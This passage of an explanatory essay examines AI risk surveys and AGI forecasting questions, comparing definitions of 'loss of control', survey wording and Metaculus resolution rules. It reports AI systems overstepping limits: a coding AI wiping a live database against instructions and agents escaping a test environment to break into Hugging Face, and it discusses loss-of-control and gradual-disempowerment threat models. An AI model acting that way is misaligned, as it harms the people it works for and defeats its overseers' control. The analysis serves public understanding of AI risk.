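Dietterich's most serious criticism is that most respondents aren't doing a careful risk analysis and don't have to justify their numbers. Grace largely accepts this. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and defends them mainly as evidence against the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Whether the true median is 5% or 2% hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters a good deal when calculating how many lives a policy would save. That calculation also depends on how much of the 5% covers outcomes in which people lose power but stay alive, which is unknown.

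### Why can researchers worry about something else?

A survey from University College London seems to contradict the ESPAI. The team asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

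The categories don't match the ESPAI's. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% concerned disempowerment, both of which could belong under "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Adding existential risk brings the total to 8.4%, or less if some answers fell into two categories. Some answers in the largest category might also reflect fear of catastrophe, since someone who wrote "bad actors" could have been thinking of fraud or of engineered plagues. Karanam notes that few respondents gave specifics about misuse.

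The two surveys also report different kinds of percentage. The 3.4% is the share of people who named existential risk as their main worry, while the 5% is the median probability given for extinction. If every researcher thought extinction had a 5% chance and deepfakes were certain to damage elections, all of them could name deepfakes as their main worry. The share would then be zero, even though the median probability was still 5%.

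How much people worry about a risk depends not only on how likely it is, but also on how bad it would be, how soon it might come and whether they can already see it happening. Answers to an open question also depend on memory. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs public surveys, notes that such questions tend to pick up the threats that are "top of mind", and that respondents can't choose a risk they have never heard of. Open questions are therefore a good measure of what researchers think about unprompted, whereas the ESPAI's questions present the risk to people who may never have considered it.

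The ESPAI found much the same pattern when it asked about concern. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 71% thought the same of worsening inequality. Grace and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether people rated a scenario highly because they thought it likely or because they thought it would be disastrous. The same sample gave a median of 5% or 10% to extinction or disempowerment, so the London team need not have reached a calmer group of researchers.

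The results are still somewhat in tension. A 5% chance that everyone alive today will die means an expected 400 million deaths, and it would be odd to believe that and worry more about misinformation. Some researchers may not have taken their own 5% very seriously. Others may have been thinking of an event in the distant future, or of people losing power but surviving.

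## What do respondents count as "loss of control"?

"Loss of control" can mean several things, including humans losing power without dying, a single AI agent ignoring its instructions for a few hours, or a system that nobody can shut down. We learn little from a percentage attached to the phrase until we know which meaning the respondents had in mind.

### From a disobedient agent to a powerless humanity

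The mildest definitions cover any AI system that people can't reliably steer. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. One of the broadest is in a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It lists behaviours such as breaking rules set by the designers or operating "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The last item is unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity", and it isn't clear whether that phrase also limits the earlier items. If it doesn't, the definition includes a customer service chatbot that hands out unauthorised refunds.

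The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This could mean losing all three abilities, just as someone who has lost the ability to read or write usually can't do either. But Stix and colleagues think that losing the ability to direct the model is arguably enough. On that reading, loss of control had already happened by 2025, when a coding AI wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

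A stricter group of definitions requires that people can't easily get control back. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required AI systems to be operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left open whether a very costly recovery would count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* settles the point by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published six months later, still uses "no clear path".

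Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, which they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. In the 130 works they reviewed to build this scale, they found only 12 passages that described a loss of control concretely enough for them to estimate its cost.

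### Four questions to ask of a definition

The definitions differ in how many AI systems they involve, how long control is lost, whether people can regain it, and how much harm follows.

| Definition | How many systems | How long | Can people regain control? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | one | not stated | not stated | unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | one | not stated | not stated | not stated |
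| Uuk and colleagues | one | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | one or more | not stated | at extreme cost or not at all | not stated |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* | one or many | not stated | no clear path | not stated |
| Stix and colleagues, bounded | not stated | not stated | yes, with difficulty | great damage |
| Stix and colleagues, strict | not stated | permanently | no | extinction or similar |

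The third row comes from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to "reliably predict or steer" a system.

Only the strictest definition depends on duration. Under the broad ones, an agent that an engineer stops after ten minutes counts as loss of control, and so does one that evades capture for a year.

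The definitions also differ on whose control matters. Uuk and colleagues refer to the developer's control, while the International AI Safety Report refers to "anyone's". If criminals steal a model and it does exactly what they ask, the developer has lost control of it, but the criminals have control.

### Losing control without disobedience

People could also hand over control a little at a time. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) distinguish loss of control *of* AI, in which a system gets around its safety measures, from loss of control *to* AI, in which people surrender control or can't resist what they don't understand. They compare the second to the way Soviet citizens gradually gave up property and free speech to a party whose leaders came to run the system mainly for its own sake.

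The best-known account of such a handover is a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who call it "gradual disempowerment". Governments and companies depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some influence over them. As AI takes over more of this work, that influence could fade even if no AI plots against anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes the result as overdependence, in which people lose survival skills or control over infrastructure, or can no longer decide collectively to switch the systems off.

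A gradual handover of power to AI is hard to place on a scale from mild to severe loss of control. A sudden takeover would begin with an AI disobeying someone, so it would meet the mild definitions before the severe ones. But in a gradual handover, every system might keep following its instructions, and humanity could lose all its power without anything happening that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill clearly covers.

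Researchers disagree about whether passively ceding control to AI counts as loss of control. The Singapore Consensus includes "passively ceding control". Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as accidental loss of control, for which he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets, though it is unclear what would trigger one if the change took decades. Uuk and colleagues leave passive loss of control out of their assessment, and Stix and colleagues leave out disempowerment because its nature is so uncertain. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the part of the EU definition that lists possible sources, which include deception, self-replication and power-seeking but not voluntary handover.

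### What did the national security survey ask?

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, started its *AI Risk Barometer* partly because it thought national security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about AI risks. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, it surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. IST recruited respondents through professional networks, so they may be unusually interested in AI risk.

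*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports respondents' estimates of the probability of "AI operating outside human control within ten years". The median was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The report defines "AGI-like" and "ASI-like" systems in a footnote, but it doesn't define "outside human control" or reproduce the questionnaire.

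IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes the same question as being about AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". If respondents saw those words, they were given a stricter definition than the International AI Safety Report's, which includes cases where regaining control is possible but very costly. If they didn't, the press release presented their answers as being about a much graver event than the one they were asked about.

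The press release also states that 33% of respondents "expected that scenario to occur", but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave it. The published quartiles show only that between a quarter and a half of respondents thought it more likely than not. According to IST, the lead author said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the median respondent thought this was twice as likely not to happen as to happen.

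Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. About 40% put it at 5% or more, and 26% at 10% or more. At the launch, the lead author presented these answers as being "specifically" about loss of control. But a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus would also count, and 72% of respondents ranked such misuse among their top three threats. The report therefore gives no estimate for catastrophe from loss of control alone.

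She added that over half of respondents put this risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. That was 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 people, less than a third of the full sample. Some of them chose the same range for both answers, so their risk estimate could still be below the level they considered acceptable.

"Catastrophe" has no more of a standard definition than "loss of control" does. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. IST's threshold is 10 million deaths, and the one in the XPT and LEAP is about 800 million.

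### How much depends on the reading?

IST's own results give a clue to how respondents understood the control question. Take someone who puts the chance of AI operating outside human control by 2036 at 33%, the median, and the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, which is more than most respondents gave. Even if every such catastrophe followed from that loss of control,

P(catastrophe, given loss of control) = 0.05 / 0.33 ≈ 15%.

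This person must think that at least 85% of the ways of losing control would not kill 10 million people by 2050. They might be picturing a temporary incident, a gradual handover in which nobody dies, or a disaster after 2050, but they can't be picturing something that almost always leads to mass death within a few years.

Other answers suggest that respondents had different things in mind. "Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" was a top-three threat for 39% of them, and one worried about not knowing which human skills had "atrophied". IST also put a much narrower question to 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts: if an AI system went beyond its intended role in cyberspace, how confident were they that its operators could bring it back under control? None were highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% thought it depended entirely on implementation. This question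 treats regaining control as possible, whereas the wording in the press release rules it out.

Mixed readings alone could produce a very wide range of answers. Suppose all respondents agree on the following chances for the next ten years:

| Event | Probability | Share of respondents who read the question this way |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent acts outside its instructions and its operators fail to stop it at first | 95% | 30% |
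| Shutting down an AI system becomes extremely costly or impossible | 20% | 40% |
| AI permanently takes power from humanity | 3% | 30% |

The median answer would be 20%, and the middle half of answers would range from 3% to 95%, even though nobody disagrees about the future. The answers IST collected were also widely spread, and its report describes them as clustering at both extremes. Respondents may have interpreted "loss of control" differently, which would explain that pattern, but so would real disagreement.

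For the same reason, IST's 33% doesn't show that security practitioners are more worried than the AI researchers in the ESPAI. The researchers' median of 10% was for extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by an inability to control AI.

### Did it already happen in 2026?

On 21 July 2026, six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reports of similar incidents at other developers followed within weeks. In IST's press release, Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, called them "loss of control of frontier models", but whether they count as that depends on how the term is defined.

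| Definition | Does the break-in count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | yes, unless every item requires harm to humanity | the agents went beyond their intended scope |
| EU Code of Practice | yes, if losing one ability is enough | OpenAI failed to direct the agents but could evidently still shut them down |
| Uuk and colleagues | yes | the developer failed to predict or steer the agents |
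| Stix and colleagues | only as "deviation" | people contained the incident, apparently without enormous damage |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | no | regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* | no | there was a clear path to regaining control |

Tkeshelashvili's own earlier paper supports the opposite view. In February, she and her colleagues called loss of control a "hypothetical state" and proposed a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Corrective measures stop working only at level 5, so on that scale the break-in would be a serious warning of loss of control but not loss of control itself.

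The International AI Safety Report, also from February, concluded that current systems did not pose immediate loss-of-control risks. The break-in doesn't contradict this under the report's strict definition, but it makes the supporting evidence look dated, since the report had found the relevant abilities only in rudimentary form and in particular laboratory settings.

The incidents could also distort any repeat of the IST survey. A respondent who answered 33% while thinking of a brief escape should now answer 100%, or ask whether past events count. A respondent who was thinking of permanent loss of control might raise their estimate by a few points or not at all. The median could then jump even if hardly anyone had become more worried about the worst outcomes.

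### What would make two percentages comparable?

To produce comparable figures, two surveys would have to give the same answers to all four questions. They would also have to say whose control matters and which abilities people must lose, and set a start date that excludes earlier incidents. One possible wording is:

> What is the probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, one or more AI systems will operate for at least 30 days in a row while no person or organisation can shut them down for less than $1 billion?

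The thresholds are arbitrary, but respondents would at least be considering the same event. A second question could ask how likely the systems would be, if this happens, to kill more than 10 million people within five years. Multiplying a respondent's two answers would give their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from this kind of loss of control, which IST's questions can't provide.

Both surveys would also have to report the same statistic, such as the median probability rather than the share of people who expect the event.

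Gradual handover needs a separate question, because people might remain technically able to shut down every system involved. The organisers could ask whether, by a given year, people will still be able to reverse their dependence on AI, and how much hardship that would cause. This is harder to define than a 30-day limit, since respondents would have to agree on who "people" are and how much hardship they would accept to regain control.

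## Who decides that AGI has arrived when a forecast comes due?

A survey team can publish a median date for AGI and never return to it, but a forecasting site that awards points for accuracy must eventually decide whether AGI has arrived. The site therefore publishes resolution criteria, the rules for settling the question. Metaculus opened two AGI questions in 2020 with more detailed rules than most surveys give, and people still dispute what would satisfy those rules.

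### Four tests and a model Ferrari

Anthony (2020) set the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In the background text, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduced, Anthony explained that expert surveys showed "a stunning diversity of opinion" and hoped that Metaculus forecasters could narrow the range.

To count as weakly general, a single system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person would find easy:

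- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person in a text conversation;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret (in "the vase didn't fit on the shelf because it was too tall", "it" is the vase);
- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training;
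- learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has harder criteria. The system must pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to expose it and can send text, images and audio. It must be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from ordinary instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a benchmark of exam questions from dozens of subjects, and solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark on its first attempt.

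Both questions require one unified system rather than a bundle of specialised programs. For the stronger question, this means the system could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress with the car.

Even these rules have changed. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the stronger question called *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its older wording also requires at least 75% in every exam subject. The text that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* copied in February 2026 has no such minimum. Without it, the criteria are slightly easier to meet, so forecasts from different years may be answering slightly different questions.

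The older wording allows three ways to settle the question, whichever comes first. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, a system's developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. A company with a commercial interest in announcing AGI could therefore settle the question without a public test, if its statement were credible enough.

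In late October 2026, Metaculus still listed both questions as open. The table shows how the median forecasts have moved since Hadshar's snapshot.

| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

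The middle half of the latest forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weakly general system, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general one. The forecast gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed, although nobody had settled the question.

Some of that may come from people who never updated an old forecast, but it can also make sense. Under the stronger question's older rules, the official date is the day the developers first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement comes later. If the weakly general question works the same way, Metaculus could decide in 2028 that the event happened in 2026.

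### Is one video game holding up the answer?

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that models had passed three of the four tests for weakly general AI, with only the Atari game left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

All of this is open to dispute. He credits three different models, but the question requires one system to do everything. A model from 2026 could surely match GPT-3 on Winograd schemas, but developers have little reason to run a test that became easy years ago. In September 2026 the AGI Society, a research association, picked out results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that included a very hard mathematics benchmark and several tests of computer use, but none of the tests from either Metaculus question.

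The Turing test is the most contentious of the four. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that it was the hardest because only it had an opponent. GPT-4.5 passed in a study where participants took it for the human 73% of the time. Traders commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about a similar test, pointed out that those conversations lasted five minutes. One who had tried the study's online version had a low opinion of the participants as judges. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the Loebner standard as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to identify the machine. The Loebner contest could have supplied an official verdict, but it has not taken place since 2019.

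An informed judge can also win easily by asking how to make a nerve agent. Most people would say that they have no idea, but a commercial chatbot will refuse and perhaps explain its principles, which gives it away. It might fail in this way however intelligent it was, because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests and to be open about being an AI. One trader on *AGI When?* thought that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as well as the test demands. Early in 2026, another Manifold trader sold their shares because they had realised that the market depended on somebody organising the test and somebody building a frontier model that would pose as human. They thought that this could delay the answer by years.

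Outsiders can't check the SAT rule's limit on exams in the training data, because developers rarely disclose exactly what that data contains. Commenters on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* assumed that every current model had been trained on SAT questions and that no developer would remove them to satisfy Metaculus. Read strictly, the rule could exclude a model that solves research-level mathematics because its training data included too many SAT exams. Some accounts of Mollick's claim also describe GPT-4's result as about 75% accuracy, but the rule requires doing better than 75% of students.

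That leaves the test on Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game. The rule limits hours of play, but a language model has probably been trained on walkthroughs of the game, and it isn't clear whether that counts as learning it from the screen. Either way, the game has little to do with why people care about AGI. If this is the only test left, the official arrival of weakly general AI depends on whether someone tries a modern model on the game.

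A forecast on such a question combines two probabilities:

P(settled by *t*) = P(a capable system exists by *t*) × P(someone proves it by *t*, given that it exists).

Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a capable system will exist by the end of 2027, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will have proved it by then. If the question requires proof, their forecast should be 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%. A reader would think the forecaster was undecided about AI, when they mostly doubt that anyone will prove the system's capability in time.

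### Do forecasters answer the criteria or the title?

Many people who forecast the "weakly general" AI question seem to have read the question's resolution rules. In October 2026, the median forecast for such a system was still ten months away, although OpenAI's president had already said he thought AGI was here. Someone who read only the title could reasonably have decided years earlier that chatbots qualified.

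The forecast has also moved little. Between October 2022 and October 2026, the median shifted only from 2028 to September 2027, while AI went from a curiosity to something that more than a billion people use. Blockchain.News reports Mollick's February 2026 observation that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. That doesn't fit well with the table, where the later forecasts are all slightly earlier than 2028, so he may have been comparing different dates. On either account, forecasters did not simply bring the date forward as the models improved, which makes sense if they were waiting for somebody to run particular tests.

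A forecaster who took every rule literally would struggle to defend a forecast of 2027. A developer would have to document the SAT data in its model's training set and let the model pretend to be human, and neither looks likely within a year. The median is easier to understand if some forecasters expect Metaculus to apply the rules leniently and others are forecasting what the question's title describes, not what its rules require.

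It is harder to tell how forecasters interpret the stronger question. Its median moved more than three years later during 2025, then about two and a half years earlier between February and October 2026. Swings that large look more like changing moods about AI in general than reactions to news about robots assembling model cars. But better AI should also bring better robots, and some of the movement could come from a change in who was forecasting. The gap between the two questions shows that people treat them differently, but forecasters who read only the titles would also give two dates, because one title has "weakly general" and the other has "general".

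Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* pays out on "yes" if the system that settles Metaculus's stronger AGI question turns out not to be AGI. In April 2026 the price implied a 76% chance of that, though this figure is little more than the opinion of the few enthusiasts who had traded. If they are right, forecasters who predict when the written criteria will be met should give earlier dates than those who predict when AGI, as they understand it, will arrive, and the published median mixes the two kinds of forecast.

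The market's own rules are much looser than the Metaculus rules. The market's creator will decide based on whether it feels absurd to call a system AGI. As a rough guide, the system should have no fundamental limitation that stops it from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war.

The Manifold market *AGI When?* shows how a single market can produce two different dates. Manifold uses it for the "Big Clock" on its AI page, which at one point showed 2031. A trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. Another explained that the clock shows the mean, so a few bets on the 2040s make its date later. According to its description, the market is meant to find the community's median.

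### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived".

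AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the launch, notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Their statements therefore couldn't settle either Metaculus question. The older rules for the stronger question allow a developer's statement to settle it, but only if the developer says that the system meets the listed criteria. Brockman would have had to say that Astra met them all, including the ability to build the model Ferrari.

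Some forecasting questions are meant to avoid the problem of defining AGI by depending only on what a company claims. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and settled the question as "no". The same question about Astra would have been much harder to settle. OpenAI's president said that, for him personally, AGI was here, and that he thought it "might be about this model". People could disagree about whether his remarks count as a claim by OpenAI.

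The society found no generally accepted test, so it compared Astra with those that researchers have proposed. The older proposals include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs that people are paid for. In a recent test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, success at eight of ten very different tasks counts as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited this test in his reply to Huang.

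Astra's results were very uneven. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which test practical work on computers. For Turing's original imitation game, the society had to use evidence from earlier GPT models. It also found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

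The comparison ran into the same problem as Mollick's list. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof had not yet been independently checked when the society published its comparison. The society points out that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. This distinction matters for the claim that one particular model is AGI, but hardly matters to someone who wants to know what AI can do.

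A definition published in advance makes it easier to check a claim that AGI has arrived. The consultancy Forrester published one, and 13 months later *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declared that Astra met it. The firm presents this as a refusal to change its definition after the fact. But Forrester both wrote the definition and judged whether Astra met it, and the stage it says Astra has reached, "competent AGI", is the lowest of four.

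A month later, the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the following year in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The last one reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Benaich has publicly graded his past predictions since the series began, and *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) gives the record as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

The Korean essay *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") concludes that it can't be (Lee, 2026). The other eight predictions describe events, though some would be hard to verify. Lee contrasts "AGI 2027" with a failed prediction from the year before, that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI shopping agents. Agents did buy things, but not enough of them, and readers learned something about the size of the market. They will learn nothing from "AGI 2027", because a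 year from now one person can say that AGI is here, another that it is far off, and nobody can prove either wrong.

Lee also allows that the prediction may be more of a flourish for the series' tenth anniversary than a measurement, and that leaving out a definition could be the more honest course, since any choice of definition largely fixes the answer. This defence is weaker because the report grades its predictions. Benaich may also have to grade "AGI 2027" before the year is over. The 2026 edition came out in October, and if the next one does too, nearly three months of 2027 will remain. He has already had this problem with a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway some of the November 2026 elections. He marked it as a partial hit while the effect on the results was still unknown.

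### Exact criteria still need a judge

Suppose Metaculus had asked whether any AI would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. It produces a numerical score, so there should be no dispute about how the question resolves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its best score was 99.9% in a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, features that OpenAI designed for its models. At the "low" reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

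Both numbers are correct, but they would settle the imaginary question in opposite ways. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, says the standard setup compares all models under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. It believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup, but it now publishes both scores. A question writer who had never heard of the second setup couldn't have specified which one to use.

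Even a perfect score would not settle whether AGI has arrived. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the more generous setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which is close to what the definition describes, but only within these games. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

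In one LEAP forecast, a rule gave a clear but unsatisfying answer. In its ninth wave, the panel forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

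The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling follows the wording, but the same order would have had a better chance of counting if it had come just before the launch. An umpire would still have had to decide whether an export-control order rests on "safety grounds". Someone who forecast early government intervention had understood the politics well but got no credit. The median expert gave only a 25% chance of a qualifying restriction by 2028, and a reader who sees that figure without the rule could easily think the panel had been proved wrong within days.

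### Precise rules or the right idea?

Precise criteria can settle a question about AGI too early or too late. The tests in the Metaculus questions are all fairly short, so a system might pass them and still be unable to run a project for a month. For anyone interested in jobs, the question would then have settled too early. Or a system might be able to do all office work but fail the model-car test, and the stronger question would stay open through an economic upheaval. Either error can carry over to other forecasts. Metaculus has a series of questions about the world "five years after AGI", on topics ranging from employment to human extinction. If they take their starting date from the stronger question, failure on the model-car test could delay them all.

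Loose criteria stay closer to what people care about, but the outcome depends heavily on who applies them. The creator of the market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 chose expert consensus over Metaculus's strict rules. This removed a limit on SAT exams that nobody could check, but a trader promptly complained that the new standard was very vague. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and traders who had already bet were then asked whether the market should adopt the Turing test rules from *AGI When?*.

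Describing a milestone in words is a possible compromise, but it can be just as hard to tell whether the milestone has been reached. The "superhuman AI researcher" that Lifland and colleagues forecast is much closer to what matters for the pace of AI progress than a video game is. But no company is likely to have to choose between using only AI researchers and using only human ones, so an outsider would have to guess which it would prefer.

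For a forecast that people will score, precise rules are probably still better, because a loose question can leave everybody believing they were right. The rules would work better if question writers chose tests that researchers already run on every new model, specified the test setup, and said in advance what happens if a test falls out of use. The title also matters. "Even odds by November 2030 that one system can survive a two-hour Turing test, build a model car and pass two benchmarks" is a clumsy headline, but unlike "AGI by 2030", it describes what the forecasters were asked.

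## What happens when a panel's later opinion settles the question?

A question writer who can't find a good test for AGI can instead ask what people will say about it. Under this method, resolution by opinion, the question resolves as "yes" when a named expert or most members of a panel say that AGI exists.

A later panel vote suits questions that nobody knows how to measure. Organisers who want to reward accuracy need an outcome to compare forecasts with, and a vote always produces one. They can also choose not to score the forecasts. In LEAP's first wave, according to Murphy and colleagues, panelists learned that the organisers would never resolve the question about the Technological Richter Scale because it was "inherently subjective", and would instead award ten $200 prizes for the best explanations.

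### Waiting for Nick Bostrom

The XPT's organisers relied on one person. They asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the 2012–13 survey with Müller, would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar gives the median answers:

| Group | Number of forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
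| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

It is easy to find out whether Bostrom has said something, and few people have thought about the subject for longer. But anyone forecasting what he will say also has to predict whether his standards might change and whether he will be healthy enough to answer. He was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100, so the longest forecast needs a rule for who would answer in his place.

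Forecasters seem to have expected Bostrom's standard to be fairly low. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AI would be able to fully replace human labour, or transform the world as deeply, by 2070. Those who had also answered the Bostrom question gave a 21% chance that he would say by 2050 that AGI exists. Someone who holds both median views must see at least an 8% chance (21 − 13) that Bostrom will announce AGI before AI meets the stricter standard. AI experts gave a 20% chance of AI meeting the stricter standard and a 46% chance of Bostrom affirming AGI, which implies at least 26%, but only five of them answered the question about Bostrom.

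The first of these forecasts comes due in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four benchmarks, while AI experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters' 1% for Bostrom may also be too low because they underestimated AI progress. But he could see an AI win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad, as happened in 2025, and still not call it AGI.

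### Scoring people on each other's opinions

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, so for the later dates it rewarded forecasters for predicting what other forecasters thought Bostrom would say.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the method, in which organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into separate teams and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If a team expects its rivals to study the question and report an honest best guess, its own best strategy is to do the same. But forecasters could instead collude or all choose the most obvious answer. The economist John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper contest with this flaw, in which readers won by picking the faces that other readers would find prettiest, whatever their own preferences. Tournament rules have to make such strategies difficult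 or unattractive.

The main benefit is speed, since forecasters find out within days how well they predicted another team's 25-year forecast. Karger and colleagues call such measures a "silver standard" and advise caution until there is evidence that the measures make estimates less noisy or less biased, or that they predict outcomes anyone can check.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes an experiment that randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, scoring against the true answers, or no scoring for accuracy. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those not scored for accuracy. They were slightly less accurate than those scored against the true answers, but that difference could be due to chance. Both scored groups spent the same amount of time and consulted the same number of sources.

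The experiment could measure accuracy only because its questions had true answers. Two teams estimating something about a disease will tend to reach similar numbers because they study the same facts. If the question is "Does AGI exist?", two teams could predict each other's answers perfectly because they share a definition of AGI that most other people would reject.

A panel that votes in 2030 will have seen what AI can do by then, whereas rival teams in 2022 were guessing. But its members will still need to decide what the words in the question mean.

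### LEAP's vote on AGI

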